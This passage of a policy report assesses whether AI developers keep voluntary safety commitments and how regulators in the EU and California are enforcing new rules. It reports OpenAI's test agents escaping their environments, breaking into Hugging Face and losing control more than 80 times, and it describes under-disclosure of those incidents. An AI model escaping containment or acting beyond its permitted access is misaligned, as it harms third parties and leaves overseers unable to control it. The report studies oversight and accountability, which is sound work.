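The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none met all three. Only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. If five companies met at most two indicators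 out of three and the rest met none, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.)

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without publishing anything about it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some of the eleven companies also do little model development of their own. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a developer can evidently publish something about its weight security without helping thieves much.

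Other scores were too generous. Most companies got full marks for watermarking AI-made images and audio, in many cases because they had no models that produced any. The 53% therefore does not estimate how many promises the companies kept. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before 2023, so they could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and about a year and a half later its agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the eight commitments was specifically about keeping an agent inside its test environment, so the break-in may not have breached any of them. But anyone who took the score as a sign of sound security would have been misled.

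### The Seoul promises and a withdrawn pledge

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, a promise that outsiders can check more easily. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Any undisclosed safety work by those eight would not fulfill their promise to publish.

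In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that did publish against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. The researchers found that even a careful reader would often be unable to tell whether a promise had been kept, because companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development.

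The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, as AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. But a company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Much of what a typical framework lacks is therefore something a competitor has already agreed to do.

The researchers also found that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

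A reasonable argument for that condition is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But if every developer applies the condition, close competitors will never pause, however dangerous their models become. SaferAI's researchers had warned two months earlier that companies could all lower their standards together if they measured their risk against their competitors'.

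Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly, so it did not break it. The change is harder to reconcile with the promise that it and the other signatories made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. No official body is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken that promise.

### Reports to the OECD

In April 2025, the OECD published the first reports under the G7's Hiroshima code, from 19 organisations. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, a small number for a scheme open to developers in many countries, although several of the largest took part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed to take part at the launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI were not among the 13, though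 they could have filed later.

The OECD concluded from the reports that leading developers are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to its press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Many described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. However, the OECD was summarizing unverified answers, and companies with poor security have little reason to volunteer.

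Some participants said that reporting had internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is plausible, since an engineer who has to explain in writing how her company protects its model weights may discover that nobody has reviewed the access list for a year. The OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review, and readers can then check whether companies that filed twice describe any improvement.

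### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission first used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. A law-firm article, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

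According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent one set of requests about security, asking developers how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they used independent evaluators, and how they monitored models on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal compliance talks.

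Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but the AI Office titled these "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the office can fine it for a misleading reply. The rules for general-purpose models distinguish less clearly between simple and binding requests. This has mattered little so far, because the major developers answered the security questions.

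On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. On 6 November the AI Office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe.

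Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the second round of questions to journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the AI Office, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

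Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. If the Commission took that view and the courts agreed, developers would know that Article 55 applies to at least some of their tests.

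In four months of enforcement, the Commission has announced no fines and made no finding of a breach. But it is in a stronger position than in May 2026, when it relied on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a model with advanced hacking skills, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had led to no such offer. The Commission can now demand access for an evaluation and is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

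### California turns to an older law

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. As Fortune (2026) reported in February, the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 holds developers to promises they write themselves, so a dispute like this depends on what the company meant by its wording.

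The far more serious break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, general laws that long predate AI agents.

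California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had identified, and that it had made a transparent effort to address the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

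OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases at most. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have harmed nobody.

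Even so, this is the best evidence yet that an investigation can bring out facts that voluntary disclosure does not. Officials used subpoenas to obtain a total, but apparently not the details that would help prevent the next case. Bonta says OpenAI answered mainly with public information and redacted messages and refused to describe all the incidents.

The penalties Bonta is asking for may be small. He wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be:

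- 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The state could argue that there were many more violations, for example by counting each misled customer separately. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the law covers the event. A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than either sum.

The case could also affect the voluntary promises that other developers make. If the court found that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, those developers would know that a state can enforce their promises through consumer law, even where no AI statute applies. Some would take more care to keep their promises, and others would publish fewer of them.

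In addition to Bonta's investigation, the Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows.

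### Effects without a fine

Counting fines is a poor way to judge these laws. South Korea's ministry has promised not to impose any in the first year, so an absence of fines before January 2027 would show only that it had kept its word. In China, a provider that changes its chatbot to pass the security assessment will not appear in any list of penalties.

It is more useful to look at what companies did because a law applied or was about to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, sent incident reports to the AI Office, though the reports were incomplete. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025 over a Californian law on training data that was to take effect three days later, arguing that it would force companies to reveal proprietary datasets. xAI would have had little reason to sue if it had expected to ignore the law safely.

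The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models, however, had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and more than 30 companies still had not published a summary of their training data. Some may have had only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. For the rest, a legal duty that no regulator could yet enforce seems to have had no more effect than the Seoul promise had on the eight companies that ignored it.

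OpenAI's behaviour since July is hard to attribute to either approach. It has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The break-in, the publicity and the prospect of investigation all came within a few weeks, and any of them could explain the changes.

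Companies have a weak record of keeping the voluntary promises that outsiders can check. Two in five Seoul signatories failed to publish a document they had promised, and most White House signatories published nothing adequate about how they protect weights. It is too early to judge the laws in the same way, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. The limited evidence so far suggests that companies disclose more when an official can compel them. There is no good public evidence that either promises or laws have made model weights harder to steal.

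### What to look for by the end of 2028

Because SB 53 now makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, researchers could score companies again on the White House study's three indicators on weight security. They would first need to update the scores to December 2025, the last month before the law took effect, to avoid crediting the law with documents published to honour the Seoul promises. If the companies SB 53 covers then improved and similar companies outside it did not, the law would be the most likely reason, although the scores would still measure only disclosure.

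The number of incidents would be a better guide to conduct. If investigators again obtained a company's full count in 2028, they could compare it with what the company had told the public and the people affected. A developer that disclosed 27 out of 80 incidents in 2026 and 70 out of 80 in 2028 would be much more open than before. Researchers would need similar figures from a developer not covered by a law to credit that law with the change.

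The Commission's response to the answers it has received will also be evidence of whether the law is enforced. It could close its inquiries without a fine because OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed their test environments. That would be a success for the law if the Commission published what had changed and an independent team confirmed it. Both companies admit the incidents, so if the Commission neither opened a case nor explained why not, critics could fairly say that it was not using its powers.

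Auditors may eventually supply evidence that does not depend on a company's own account. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian bills, one requiring AI auditors to register and one letting the state accredit independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, and that Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The laws don't require developers to have an audit, so those with the most to hide may not commission one.

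Supporters of voluntary rules need a different kind of case, in which a developer keeps an expensive promise that no law requires it to keep. For example, a company might hold back a profitable model for six months because its weights were not yet secure enough under the company's own framework, while a close competitor released one. If an outside reviewer confirmed the reason for the delay, the case would be better evidence for the voluntary approach than any score based on published documents. Several such cases would show that developers sometimes keep their promises despite competition.
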